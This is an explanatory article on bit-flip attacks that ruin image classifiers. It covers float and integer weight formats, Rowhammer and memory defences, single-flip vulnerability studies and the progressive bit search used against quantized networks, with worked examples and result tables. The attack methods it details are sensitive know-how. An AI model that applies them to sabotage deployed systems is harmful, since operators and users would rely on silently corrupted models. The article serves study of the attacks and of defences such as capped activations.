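# Bit-flip attacks that destroy neural network accuracy

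## How weights are stored and how memory bits flip

A bit-flip attack changes a neural network's behaviour by flipping individual bits of its stored data from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The attacker does not alter the inputs or retrain the network. *ObfusBFA* (2025), a paper on defences, divides these attacks by their aim. A targeted attack changes the answers for chosen inputs and keeps the others intact, while an untargeted attack lowers the network's overall accuracy. An untargeted attack taken far enough leaves a network that still runs but whose answers are no better than guesses. Research on attacks of this kind began with fault studies on small image classifiers in 2017, and by 2026 it had extended to language models and error-corrected graphics memory.

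The attack works because computers store numbers in formats where some bits affect the value far more than others, and because a physical flaw in common memory chips lets one program flip bits that belong to another.

### From weights to a prediction

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers called weights, usually adds more learned numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The output of each layer is the input of the next. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

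*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) points out that after training, a network's weights stay unchanged in memory while it serves requests. A corrupted weight therefore affects every later input until somebody loads a clean copy. How much it matters depends on the size of the corrupted weight. If a layer adds up several hundred products, a weight of 0.05 times an input of 2 contributes 0.1 to the sum. If that weight becomes 3,000, the product becomes 6,000 and the other terms hardly affect the sum. The next layer then multiplies this outsized number by its own weights.

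Bit-flip attacks can reduce a network's accuracy only to about the level of random guessing. That level is 10% for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures with ten equally common classes, and 0.1% for ImageNet, which has a thousand. A network that gives every picture the same answer also scores this much, since it is right whenever that class comes up. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) explain in *Bit-Flip Attack* that their method cannot push accuracy down to zero because a single altered network has to process pictures from every class, whereas someone who manipulates pictures can tailor each change to one picture. They count a network as destroyed once its accuracy falls below 11% on CIFAR-10 or below 0.2% on ImageNet.

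To compare networks that start from different levels, Hong and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The relative accuracy drop is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a drop of 0.5. A weight counts as vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits can cause a drop of more than 0.1. The largest possible drop depends partly on the number of classes. A ten-class network that falls from 92% to guessing has a drop of 0.89, whereas a thousand-class network that falls from 76% to guessing has a drop of 0.999. Both networks are equally useless afterwards, so a reported drop of 99% may reflect the number of classes more than the strength of the attack.

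### Number formats

Networks come in several number formats, and the format decides what a flip can do. FP32, the traditional one, uses 32 bits per weight: one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent bits give a power of two and the mantissa bits give the digits, much as in scientific notation. For ordinary values the rule is

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

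The offset of 127 lets the exponent field represent negative powers without its own sign bit. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, which leaves one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers about the same range as FP32 with fewer significant digits. FP16 also has 16 bits, split into one sign bit, five exponent bits with an offset of 15, and ten mantissa bits. Its largest value is 65,504, compared with about 3.4 × 10^38 for FP32.

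A weight of 0.05, an ordinary value in a trained network, is 1.6 × 2^−5 in binary scientific notation. FP32 stores its exponent as −5 + 127 = 122, or 01111010 in bits. Flipping the leading 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128 and gives about 1.7 × 10^37. BF16 has the same exponent field, so the flip has the same effect. In FP16 the stored exponent is 10, or 01010, and its top bit is worth only 16, so flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and gives about 3,277.

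The same flip is possible in almost every weight, because trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, and the top exponent bit is 0 for any number with magnitude below 2. Flipping the sign bit, by contrast, only changes 0.05 to −0.05.

Flipping a mantissa bit changes a weight only slightly. The top mantissa bit has the largest effect, and flipping it changes a weight of 0.05 to about 0.034 in all three formats. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit in FP32 changes the same weight by about four billionths. Hong and colleagues illustrate the contrast between mantissa and exponent flips with the value 0.15625. A flip in the lower mantissa changes it by less than 0.00001, while a flip of the top exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2^125.

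INT8 works on another principle. It is the usual result of quantization, which means storing weights in fewer bits, typically as small integers that share a scale factor. The scale factor is the number by which a group of quantized weights is multiplied to recover real values. Rakin and colleagues use one scale factor per layer and obtain it by dividing the layer's largest weight by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale factor is 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 5. The eight bits follow the two's-complement convention, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

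integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

The integer 5 is 00000101 in binary. Flipping the top bit, which acts as the sign bit, gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight becomes −1.23. Flipping the next bit down instead gives 69, and the weight becomes 0.69.

| Format | 0.05 as stored | Most damaging single flip | Weight afterwards | Change from flipping the lowest bit |
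|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 01111010 10011001100110011001101 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^37 | about 0.000000004 |
| BF16 | 0 01111010 1001101 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^37 | about 0.0002 |
| FP16 | 0 01010 1001100110 | top exponent bit | about 3,277 | about 0.00003 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 00000101 | sign bit | −1.23 | 0.01 |

Flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 quantization steps, which is about the size of the largest weight already in the layer. An attacker therefore has to find weights where a bounded error does harm. This is why Rakin and colleagues needed a search algorithm to attack quantized networks, whereas flipping one top exponent bit was enough to ruin their full-precision network. However, the bound does not apply to scale factors, which often remain in floating point, and a flip in a scale factor alters every weight in its group.

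### Memory cells, Rowhammer and the defences

Large networks keep their weights in DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor acts as the switch to it. Cells are arranged in rows, and all the cells in a row share a control wire called the wordline. To read any data, the memory controller must open, or activate, the whole row, which copies its contents into a buffer. It must then close that row before opening another in the same bank. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes graphics memory in which a row holds one to two kilobytes, or 512 to 1,024 weights in FP16. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) explains that the capacitors leak charge, so the memory controller must restore the charge of every row at regular intervals. This is called refresh, and a full round takes 32 milliseconds in current DDR5 memory.

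Rowhammer is an effect in which rapidly and repeatedly opening and closing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows that nobody has accessed. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the 2014 experiments that established it. Those experiments tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found flips in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. Bits in the most sensitive rows flipped after about 139,000 activations of a nearby row. A cell flips only if the disturbance builds up before the next refresh restores its charge, and the errors disappeared at refresh intervals of 8 milliseconds or less. More than 70% of the affected cells failed in every one of ten test rounds, so someone who has tested a chip once knows roughly which cells will flip again.

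Hammering flips bits by moving electrons into or out of memory cells. According to *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), defects in the silicon near the hammered wordline capture electrons while the row is open and release them when it closes. In half of the neighbouring row's cells, some of these electrons drift in and lower the voltage until a stored 1 reads as a 0. Modern chips place the wordline differently relative to the other half. While the wordline is open, it pulls electrons out of those cells, and because not all of them return, a 0 eventually reads as a 1. Tests on DDR4 chips matched both mechanisms.

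In the newer tests, the direction in which a cell flipped depended on which neighbouring row the experimenters hammered, whereas Kim and colleagues had concluded that disturbance only drains charge and that any given cell can fail in only one direction. *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists data pattern, temperature, the time a row stays open and the position of the cell as strong influences on disturbance, in addition to the number of activations. Flip direction constrains an attacker, because ruining a floating-point weight through its top exponent bit requires a cell that flips from 0 to 1.

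Chips became much more sensitive as manufacturers shrank them. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, report that the minimum number of activations needed to cause a flip fell from 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, and is between 5,000 and 12,000 for recent DDR5 chips. The 2014 figure is for hammering on one side of a row and the later ones are for hammering on both sides, which is more effective, so the real drop is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. A DDR5 bank allows about 620,000 activations within one refresh round, more than fifty times what a flip requires.

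Manufacturers responded with target row refresh (TRR), a defence inside the memory chip that looks for heavily accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. According to Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Loaded Dice*, the chip either records suspicious rows in a small tracker for each bank, typically with 4 to 28 entries, or samples rows at random, and it does the extra refreshes in time set aside for ordinary ones. A bank has thousands of rows, so the tracker cannot follow them all, and researchers have defeated TRR on both DDR4 and DDR5. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that vendors advertised their DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer until his group and its collaborators refuted the claim in 2020. The DDR5 standard now includes a stronger, optional defence that counts the activations of every row, but it slowed programs by 14% on average in simulations by Woo and colleagues.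 Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud operators have begun to reuse modules from retired servers, which could keep today's vulnerable DDR5 in service for more than a decade.

Error-correcting code (ECC) handles flips after they happen. The memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, computed from overlapping groups of the data bits. When the controller reads the block, it recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies a single wrong bit, which the controller then inverts. The common kind, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), repairs one wrong bit per block and detects two but cannot repair them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that with three or more wrong bits, the controller can mistake the pattern for a different single error, invert a bit that was correct and pass on corrupted data without warning. SECDED has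 never fully protected against Rowhammer, since Kim and colleagues had already found as many as four flips in a single cache line, the small unit in which processors fetch memory. It does make attacks considerably harder, because an isolated flip achieves nothing and several must fall within one block.

### What the attacker knows, and which flips are real

Most papers assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's architecture and weights. Rakin and colleagues assume an attacker who can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the error, but who has no access to the training data or the training procedure. This is plausible because many companies build on published networks, which anyone can download. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only send queries to the network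 but has already worked out the sequence of its operations and the dimensions of its weight matrices.

An attacker who knows the network still needs a way to alter its memory. For Rowhammer, researchers usually assume that the attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers share hardware. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists other methods, including voltage glitches and lasers, which generally require physical access to the device.

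Published results also differ in whether the researchers flipped bits in a physical memory chip. In many experiments, including those of Rakin and colleagues, they changed the stored weights in software and measured the accuracy afterwards, citing Rowhammer as the way an attacker might do the same. These simulations show how fragile the network is, but not whether an attacker could obtain those particular flips. Software lets the experimenter choose any bit, whereas a real chip has a limited set of cells that flip, at fixed places and not always in the desired direction. Hong and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by simulating their Rowhammer attack with a database of flips that other researchers had measured in 12 sets of memory chips.

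Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and used the flips to corrupt networks running on it. They obtained eight flips across the four memory banks they tested, with ECC switched off. With so few usable cells, the attacker has to record their locations (a flip profile) and then steer the victim's weights onto them (memory massaging). An experiment that edits the weights in a file skips both steps.

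## 2017 to 2019: one flipped bit can ruin a full-precision network

Before 2019, researchers mostly expected neural networks to tolerate small memory errors. A network has more weights than its task needs, so engineers can prune it, deleting many of the weights to save space and time while barely changing its accuracy. Hong and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Qin, Sun and Vucinic corrupted 2,600 of the 2.5 million weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier with random errors, and the classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. Many people inferred that an attacker would also struggle to do serious harm by corrupting a few weights, and *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) still describes fault tolerance as the usual assumption. However, pruning only sets weights to zero, so it does not show what happens when a weight becomes enormous.

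### An attack on a single bias

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) described two targeted attacks in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. Both alter a network's stored weights and biases to make it assign a chosen picture to a chosen wrong class.

Their single bias attack changes one number. In the last layer, a class's score is a weighted sum plus that class's bias, so adding 5 to the bias adds 5 to the score, whatever the picture shows. A large enough increase makes the network choose that class. It also does so for other pictures, which is why *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the method as suited to attackers who do not need to stay hidden. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, add that changing a bias in an earlier layer works only in networks that use ReLU, and that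 the change has to be drastic.

The gradient descent attack is meant to be stealthier. It uses gradients to find small changes to many weights that together move the chosen picture into the wrong class. It then cancels the smallest changes one after another, as long as the attack still works. Even then, Dumont and colleagues put the number of altered weights in the hundreds for a typical CIFAR-10 network. The attack also causes the network to misclassify some other pictures. In a comparison in *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the method of Liu and colleagues lowered accuracy by 3.86% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by 2.35% on CIFAR-10.

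Liu and colleagues tested both attacks only in simulation and named lasers and Rowhammer as possible ways to carry them out. The results were mixed evidence of fragility, since altering one bias could override a network's answer, but changing hundreds of weights barely reduced overall accuracy.

### Flipping every bit of 19 networks

Hong and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in 19 FP32 image classifiers and recorded the accuracy after each flip. Eight of the networks classified MNIST digits, six classified CIFAR-10 images, and five classified ImageNet images. The ImageNet networks were AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3.

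On the MNIST networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter and tested the network after each flip on the whole validation set, the labelled pictures kept back from training. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days. For the larger networks, they therefore used a tenth of the validation pictures and flipped only exponent bits, since the MNIST results had shown that other bits rarely matter. For ImageNet, they also limited the flips to the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters, repeating the draw five times. Skipping bits can only miss vulnerable parameters, so the figures for the larger networks are more likely too low than too high.

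| Dataset | Networks | Parameters per network | Bits tested | Share of parameters vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 21,840 to 85,670 | all bits of all parameters | 45% to 51%; 99% in one network |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 197,726 to 14.7 million | exponent bits of all parameters | 41% to 47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 25.6 to 138 million | top exponent bit of 20,000 parameters | 41% to 49% |

A parameter counts as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits can cause a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1, but a network that falls from 90% to 80% meets that threshold and remains usable. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the count with stricter thresholds. In one MNIST network, 40% of the parameters could still cause a drop of more than 0.5. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the share hardly changed even at a threshold of 0.8, so a harmful flip in these networks usually destroyed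 most of the network's accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, most of the 19 networks have at least one parameter that can cause an accuracy drop of more than 90%, but according to its introduction, all 19 do. The abstract is more plausible, because a ten-class network reduced to guessing has a drop of less than 90%.

### How one weight spoils every answer

A flip of the top exponent bit turns an FP32 weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10^37. Suppose this weight, w, belongs to a neuron in the middle of the network, a neuron being one unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU. Suppose also that the input x arriving at the weight is 0.5. The product is then about 8.5 × 10^36. The neuron's other terms are ordinary numbers, and FP32 keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding them changes nothing. The sum is positive, so ReLU passes it on unchanged:

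neuron's output H ≈ w × x

Every neuron j in the next layer multiplies H by its own weight vⱼ. Where vⱼ is negative, the result is hugely negative and ReLU replaces it with zero. Where vⱼ is positive, the result is again enormous:

output of neuron j ≈ H × max(0, vⱼ)

If the layer after that is the last one, it computes the score of each class c with a further set of weights, u:

score of class c ≈ H × Σⱼ u(c, j) × max(0, vⱼ)

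The sum on the right contains only weights, which are the same for every picture. The picture affects only H, and H multiplies all the scores equally, so it cannot change which class scores highest. The network now gives the same answer for every picture, and its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. With more layers in between, the huge value still far outweighs the ordinary ones at each step. If it grows past the largest number FP32 can hold, the computer records it as infinity, and any later sum of positive and negative infinity is undefined.

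The enlarged weight may not affect every picture, because ReLU produces many zeros. If the weight's input x is zero for a particular picture, the weight contributes nothing and the network's output doesn't change. This is one reason the damage varies from weight to weight. Zeros offer less protection in convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image classifiers, because these layers apply the same weight at many positions in the picture, and a non-zero input at any one of them is enough to cause damage.

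### What makes a weight vulnerable

The position and direction of the flip matter most. Nearly all the harmful flips that Hong and colleagues found were in the exponent, especially in its top bit. Flipping one of the three exponent bits below the top one is mostly harmless, because those bits are already 1 in weights of ordinary size, so the flip makes the weight smaller. In the five networks for which the paper reports direction, every harmful flip went from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet had 1,185,964 such flips spread over 1,185,957 vulnerable parameters, so almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit. Sign flips did no serious harm, since they change a typical weight by at most 2.

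The sign of the weight explains why the vulnerable share is often close to one half. An enlarged negative weight usually makes its neuron's sum hugely negative, and ReLU turns that into zero. The network then loses one neuron among many, and its redundancy compensates for the loss. Trained weights spread roughly evenly around zero, so about half of them have this protection. Hong and colleagues observed exceptions in the first and last layers, where negative weights were vulnerable too. They suggest that a fault in the first layer acts like a corrupted input image, and they point out that the last layer has no ReLU after it to remove large negative values.

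Changing the activation function, the simple function applied to each sum, gave the clearest test of this explanation. The researchers trained one MNIST network with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small learned factor instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. With the rest of the design unchanged, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

Widening a network barely changed the share of its parameters that were vulnerable, contrary to the belief that redundancy protects it. Wider networks therefore had more weights that could ruin them. Doubling the width of an MNIST network's layers raised its parameter count from 21,840 to 85,670, while the vulnerable share went from 50.2% to 50.0%. On CIFAR-10, the share was 46.7% for the narrower network and 46.8% for the wider one.

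Two common training techniques also made little difference. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them, and batch normalization rescales the values passing between layers to a standard range. Hong and colleagues expected both to help because they tend to keep weights small, but the largest reduction in vulnerability they saw was 6.3 percentage points. A flip can multiply a weight by 2^128, so halving the weight beforehand hardly matters. The stored averages and variances that batch normalization uses were resistant to flips.

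Architecture mattered little as well. InceptionV3 had the lowest share among the ImageNet networks, at 40.8%, but it includes auxiliary classifiers used only during training. Without their parameters, the share was 46.5%.

### Surgical and blind attackers

These measurements assume that an attacker can flip the required bit. Hong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker by how much control they have over Rowhammer. A surgical attacker can flip a bit at a chosen location in the victim's memory, while a blind attacker can cause flips in the memory of the victim's program but cannot choose where.

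A surgical attacker who knows the network can pick a vulnerable weight and even choose how far accuracy drops. One who does not know the network can still target the top exponent bit of any weight, which works about 42% of the time in VGG16. Knowing the network does not help a blind attacker, whose flips are random. Because usually only one of a weight's 32 bits matters, the researchers estimate that a random flip in VGG16's parameters has about a 1.3% chance of doing damage.

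That estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment on random errors. At 1.3% per flip, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 harmful ones, which should have ruined the classifier. Both results can be correct only if the earlier experiment used errors less damaging than random bit flips or a number format less vulnerable than FP32.

Hong and colleagues used 12 sets of memory chips to simulate both attackers. The number of cells that flipped from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 in the sturdiest set to 21,538 in the most fragile. The researchers had first implemented the steps of the attack on a physical machine, but decided after preliminary tests that results from their own chips would be hard to generalise. A physical demonstration on a graphics card followed only in 2025.

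"Terminal Brain Damage" counted how many memory rows a surgical attacker would have to hammer before finding a cell that matched a vulnerable weight. The median was 64 rows, the best case 4 and the worst 4,679. At an assumed 200 milliseconds per row, this takes between about one second and 16 minutes. The numbers were identical for all five ImageNet networks because each has so many vulnerable weights that almost any suitable cell will match one, so the search time depended on the memory chip rather than the network.

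To place the victim's weight in that cell, the researchers used memory deduplication, which lets programs or virtual machines with identical data share a single copy. This requires the attacker to know part of the network's contents and the host to have deduplication switched on. Their 100% success rate for a surgical attacker with full knowledge depends on these assumptions.

An attacker can get partial knowledge of a private network from a public one, because companies often build a classifier by copying the early layers of a published network and training only the rest. Hong and colleagues tested traffic-sign and flower classifiers built this way from VGG16 and ResNet50. Every vulnerable weight they found in the copied layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the new classifier, so an attacker could find weights to target in the private network by studying the public one.

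The simulation of the blind attacker covered only VGG16, with 25 runs on each of the 12 chip sets and at most 300 hammering attempts per run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1. Results again varied widely by chip set, from 24 successful runs on the most vulnerable set to one on the least vulnerable. In that one run, a single flip caused a drop of 0.9992, one of the largest in the experiment.

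The victim's program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs, even though flips could land in its code as well as its data. Weights take up most of the program's memory, so most flips hit them. A crash would alert the operator, whereas a network that keeps running with ruined weights may go unnoticed for longer. The simulation favoured the attacker by confining all flips to the victim's program. The researchers argue that an attacker can do this by influencing how the system allocates memory. Otherwise, flips could hit other programs or the operating system.

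### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy that Hong and colleagues tried was to cap the values that pass between layers. ReLU6 works like ReLU but replaces anything above 6 with 6, so a value of 10^36 becomes 6 and no longer dominates the other neurons' outputs. In an MNIST network trained with ReLU6 from the start, the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 50.2% to 1.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. Tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, reduced the share to 2.3% but lowered accuracy by nearly one percentage point.

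For a large network that already exists, an operator would prefer to swap the function without retraining. This costs much more, because such a network relies on values above 6. The researchers therefore also tried a cap for each layer equal to the largest value seen there on the validation pictures:

| Network (ImageNet) | Activation function | Accuracy | Share of parameters vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
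| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | cap fitted to each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | cap fitted to each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

The fitted caps removed most of the vulnerability without reducing accuracy on these pictures, so they are the better choice of the two. They do not protect the last layer, because its scores do not pass through a capped function. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one vulnerable weight, and 12% of VGG16's weights, more than 16 million, are still vulnerable.

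The other remedy was quantization, which Hong and colleagues tested on one small MNIST network in which 49% of the parameters had been vulnerable. With 8-bit quantization, they found no vulnerable parameters, and accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. A version with nearly all weights reduced to −1 or 1 had 1% vulnerable parameters, mostly in the first and last layers, and an accuracy of 98.4%. They considered training the main drawback because they assumed that a large network would need retraining from scratch, which can take a week on a supercomputing cluster. They tested only one flip at a time, and Rakin and colleagues showed in the same year that a few well-chosen flips together can destroy a quantized network's accuracy.

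## 2019: progressive bit search against quantized networks

Networks with 8-bit integer weights looked safer than full-precision ones because a bit flip can't make a weight much larger than the largest one already in its layer. When a neuron adds up several hundred products, the other terms can outweigh a single wrong one of ordinary size. The single-flip test on an 8-bit MNIST network had found no vulnerable weights. 8-bit networks are also common, since chips such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit work with 8-bit numbers.

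Rakin and colleagues quantized ResNet-18, a widely used ImageNet classifier, to 8 bits and destroyed its accuracy with 13 chosen bit flips. In a control experiment, they flipped 100 randomly chosen bits of randomly chosen weights, and accuracy fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. One bit in eight is a sign bit, so about 12 of the random flips should have caused the largest change that an 8-bit weight can undergo, and the network tolerated them. The harm therefore depends mainly on which weights the attacker changes, and the researchers developed progressive bit search to find those weights.

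### The gradient of a single bit

ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million weight bits. Testing each one separately would take far too long, and testing combinations of 13 would be impossible. Gradients provide a rough estimate of how flipping each bit would affect the loss, for all the bits at once.

The loss, L, measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. The attack flips bits to raise the loss, which training lowers by changing the weights. The gradient for a weight w, g = ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Backpropagation, the standard procedure in training, computes g for every weight in one backward pass through the network.

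To get from weights to bits, write the weight as its scale factor s times its stored integer:

w = s × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀)

A stored bit can only be 0 or 1, but the formula also works for values in between, so it has a derivative. By the chain rule, the gradient of a bit is the gradient of the weight times the amount by which that bit moves the weight:

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2^i × s × g, for bits 0 to 6

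∂L/∂b₇ = −128 × s × g, for the sign bit

The minus sign appears because setting the sign bit to 1 lowers the weight. A flip from 0 to 1 raises a bit by 1, and a flip from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1, which gives

estimated change in loss = (new bit − old bit) × ∂L/∂bᵢ

A flip should therefore raise the loss if the bit is 0 and its gradient is positive, or if the bit is 1 and its gradient is negative. In the other two cases, the flip should lower the loss, so the algorithm doesn't flip the bit. Rakin, He and Fan adapted this idea from attacks on images, in which the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A pixel's value can usually go up or down, but a bit can only flip to its other value, so the algorithm has to check that the flip would raise the loss.

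### A worked example

For example, suppose a layer with a scale factor of 0.01 has two weights. Weight A is the integer 5 (00000101 in binary), which stands for 0.05, and its gradient is +0.2. Weight B is the integer 3 (00000011), which stands for 0.03, and its gradient is −0.5. The loss rises if A increases or if B decreases.

| Weight | Flip | New value | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
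| A | sign bit, 0 to 1 | −1.23 | −0.256 |
| A | bit 6, 0 to 1 | 0.69 | +0.128 |
| A | bit 2, 1 to 0 | 0.01 | −0.008 |
| B | sign bit, 0 to 1 | −1.25 | +0.64 |
| B | bit 6, 0 to 1 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
| B | bit 1, 1 to 0 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

A's sign bit has the largest gradient of its eight bits, but flipping it would make A smaller and lower the loss. The most harmful flip in A is bit 6, which has a gradient of 64 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.128. B's sign bit has a gradient of −128 × 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.64, and since the bit is 0, flipping it to 1 raises the loss. The search therefore flips B's sign bit, which changes B from 0.03 to −1.25.

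Flipping a weight's sign bit is harmful when the weight and its gradient have opposite signs. This flip moves the weight at least twice as far as any other, so in a layer with thousands of weights, the top candidate will usually be a sign bit. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) confirmed this in *HASHTAG*, a paper on detecting these attacks. They ran the published attack code on two networks at several bit widths, and most of the flips it chose changed the sign of a weight.

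The figure of 0.64 is only a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate while B moves by 1.28, over 40 times B's original size. The rate can change well before that, for instance when a neuron's sum becomes negative and ReLU starts to output zero. If h is the rate at which the gradient itself changes, a better approximation for a change of Δw in the weight is

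change in loss ≈ g·Δw + ½·h·(Δw)²

For B's sign bit, this gives 0.64 + 0.82h. If h is −1, the result is −0.18, so the flip would help the network. An attacker can use gradients to find promising bits, but has to test the flips to know their effects.

### One round of the search

In its standard form, progressive bit search flips one bit per round. The attacker first runs a batch of pictures through the network and computes the gradients of all the bits. The in-layer search then ranks the bits within each layer by the size of their gradients and selects the top one that passes the check on direction as that layer's candidate.

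The attacker then tests each layer's candidate in turn by flipping it, running the batch again, recording the new loss and restoring the bit. In the cross-layer search, the algorithm compares these losses and permanently flips the candidate that produced the highest one. Suppose A and B were in different layers, and flipping A's bit 6 raised the measured loss by 0.9 while flipping B's sign bit raised it by 0.3. The algorithm would choose A's bit, although flipping B's had the higher estimate.

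The next round recomputes all the gradients on the altered network, because the first flip changes the values that reach other weights, and a flip that would have been harmless before may now do damage. The rounds continue until accuracy falls to the attacker's target or the number of flips reaches a preset limit.

The trials correct only some of the errors in the estimates. Each round tests one bit per layer, so it misses a more harmful bit if the estimates ranked it second in its layer. The method also takes the most damaging flip it finds at each step, without searching for bits that do more damage together. A result of 13 flips therefore shows that 13 are enough, but a smaller set may exist.

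### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. They trained each one with 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit weights, and accuracy before the attack was between 91.5% and 93.6%. They ran five trials per network, each with a different random batch of 128 test images. The table gives the median number of flips that brought accuracy below 11% over the five trials, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets.

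| Network (CIFAR-10) | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

Of the 60 trials, 49 needed 20 flips or fewer. Storing the weights in fewer bits did not consistently protect these networks. Trials of the same network at the same bit width differed only in the batch of images, but their flip counts could vary widely. For the 4-bit ResNet-44, four trials took 14 to 16 flips and the fifth took 50. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of how many flips the attack needs. The algorithm can also undo its own earlier flips, but this happened in only one trial, where 23 flips left 21 bits changed.

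For ImageNet, the researchers quantized published networks to 8 bits without retraining them, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They ran the attack with batches of 256 images and stopped when accuracy fell below 0.2%.

| Network (ImageNet) | Weight bits | Accuracy before attack | Median flips in 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488.8 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.50% | 13 |
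| ResNet-34 | 174.4 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204.5 million | 75.84% | 11 |

The attack's best-known result, that 13 flips among 93 million bits reduce a network to random guessing, comes from the ResNet-18 row. The 13 is a median, so some trials needed more flips. The paper's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 69.8%, but that is the accuracy of the full-precision network. The 8-bit network that the researchers attacked started at 69.5%. For ResNet-50, 11 flips are about 0.000005% of the bits, slightly more than the paper's figure of 0.000003%.

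Larger networks were not reliably harder to attack either. On CIFAR-10, the deepest network usually needed the most flips, but on ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed slightly fewer than ResNet-18 despite having more than twice as many weights.

### How far the counts depend on the experiment

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the published code 50 times on each of six 8-bit networks, with a different random seed each time. They stopped each run only when accuracy fell below the level of guessing, which is slightly stricter than the original criterion. The attack took an average of 8 flips for ResNet-18, 9 for ResNet-34, 25 for AlexNet and only 3 for MobileNetV2, a compact ImageNet network designed for phones. On CIFAR-10, it took an average of 18 flips for ResNet-20 and 90 for VGG-11, an older design without the shortcut connections that ResNets have between layers.

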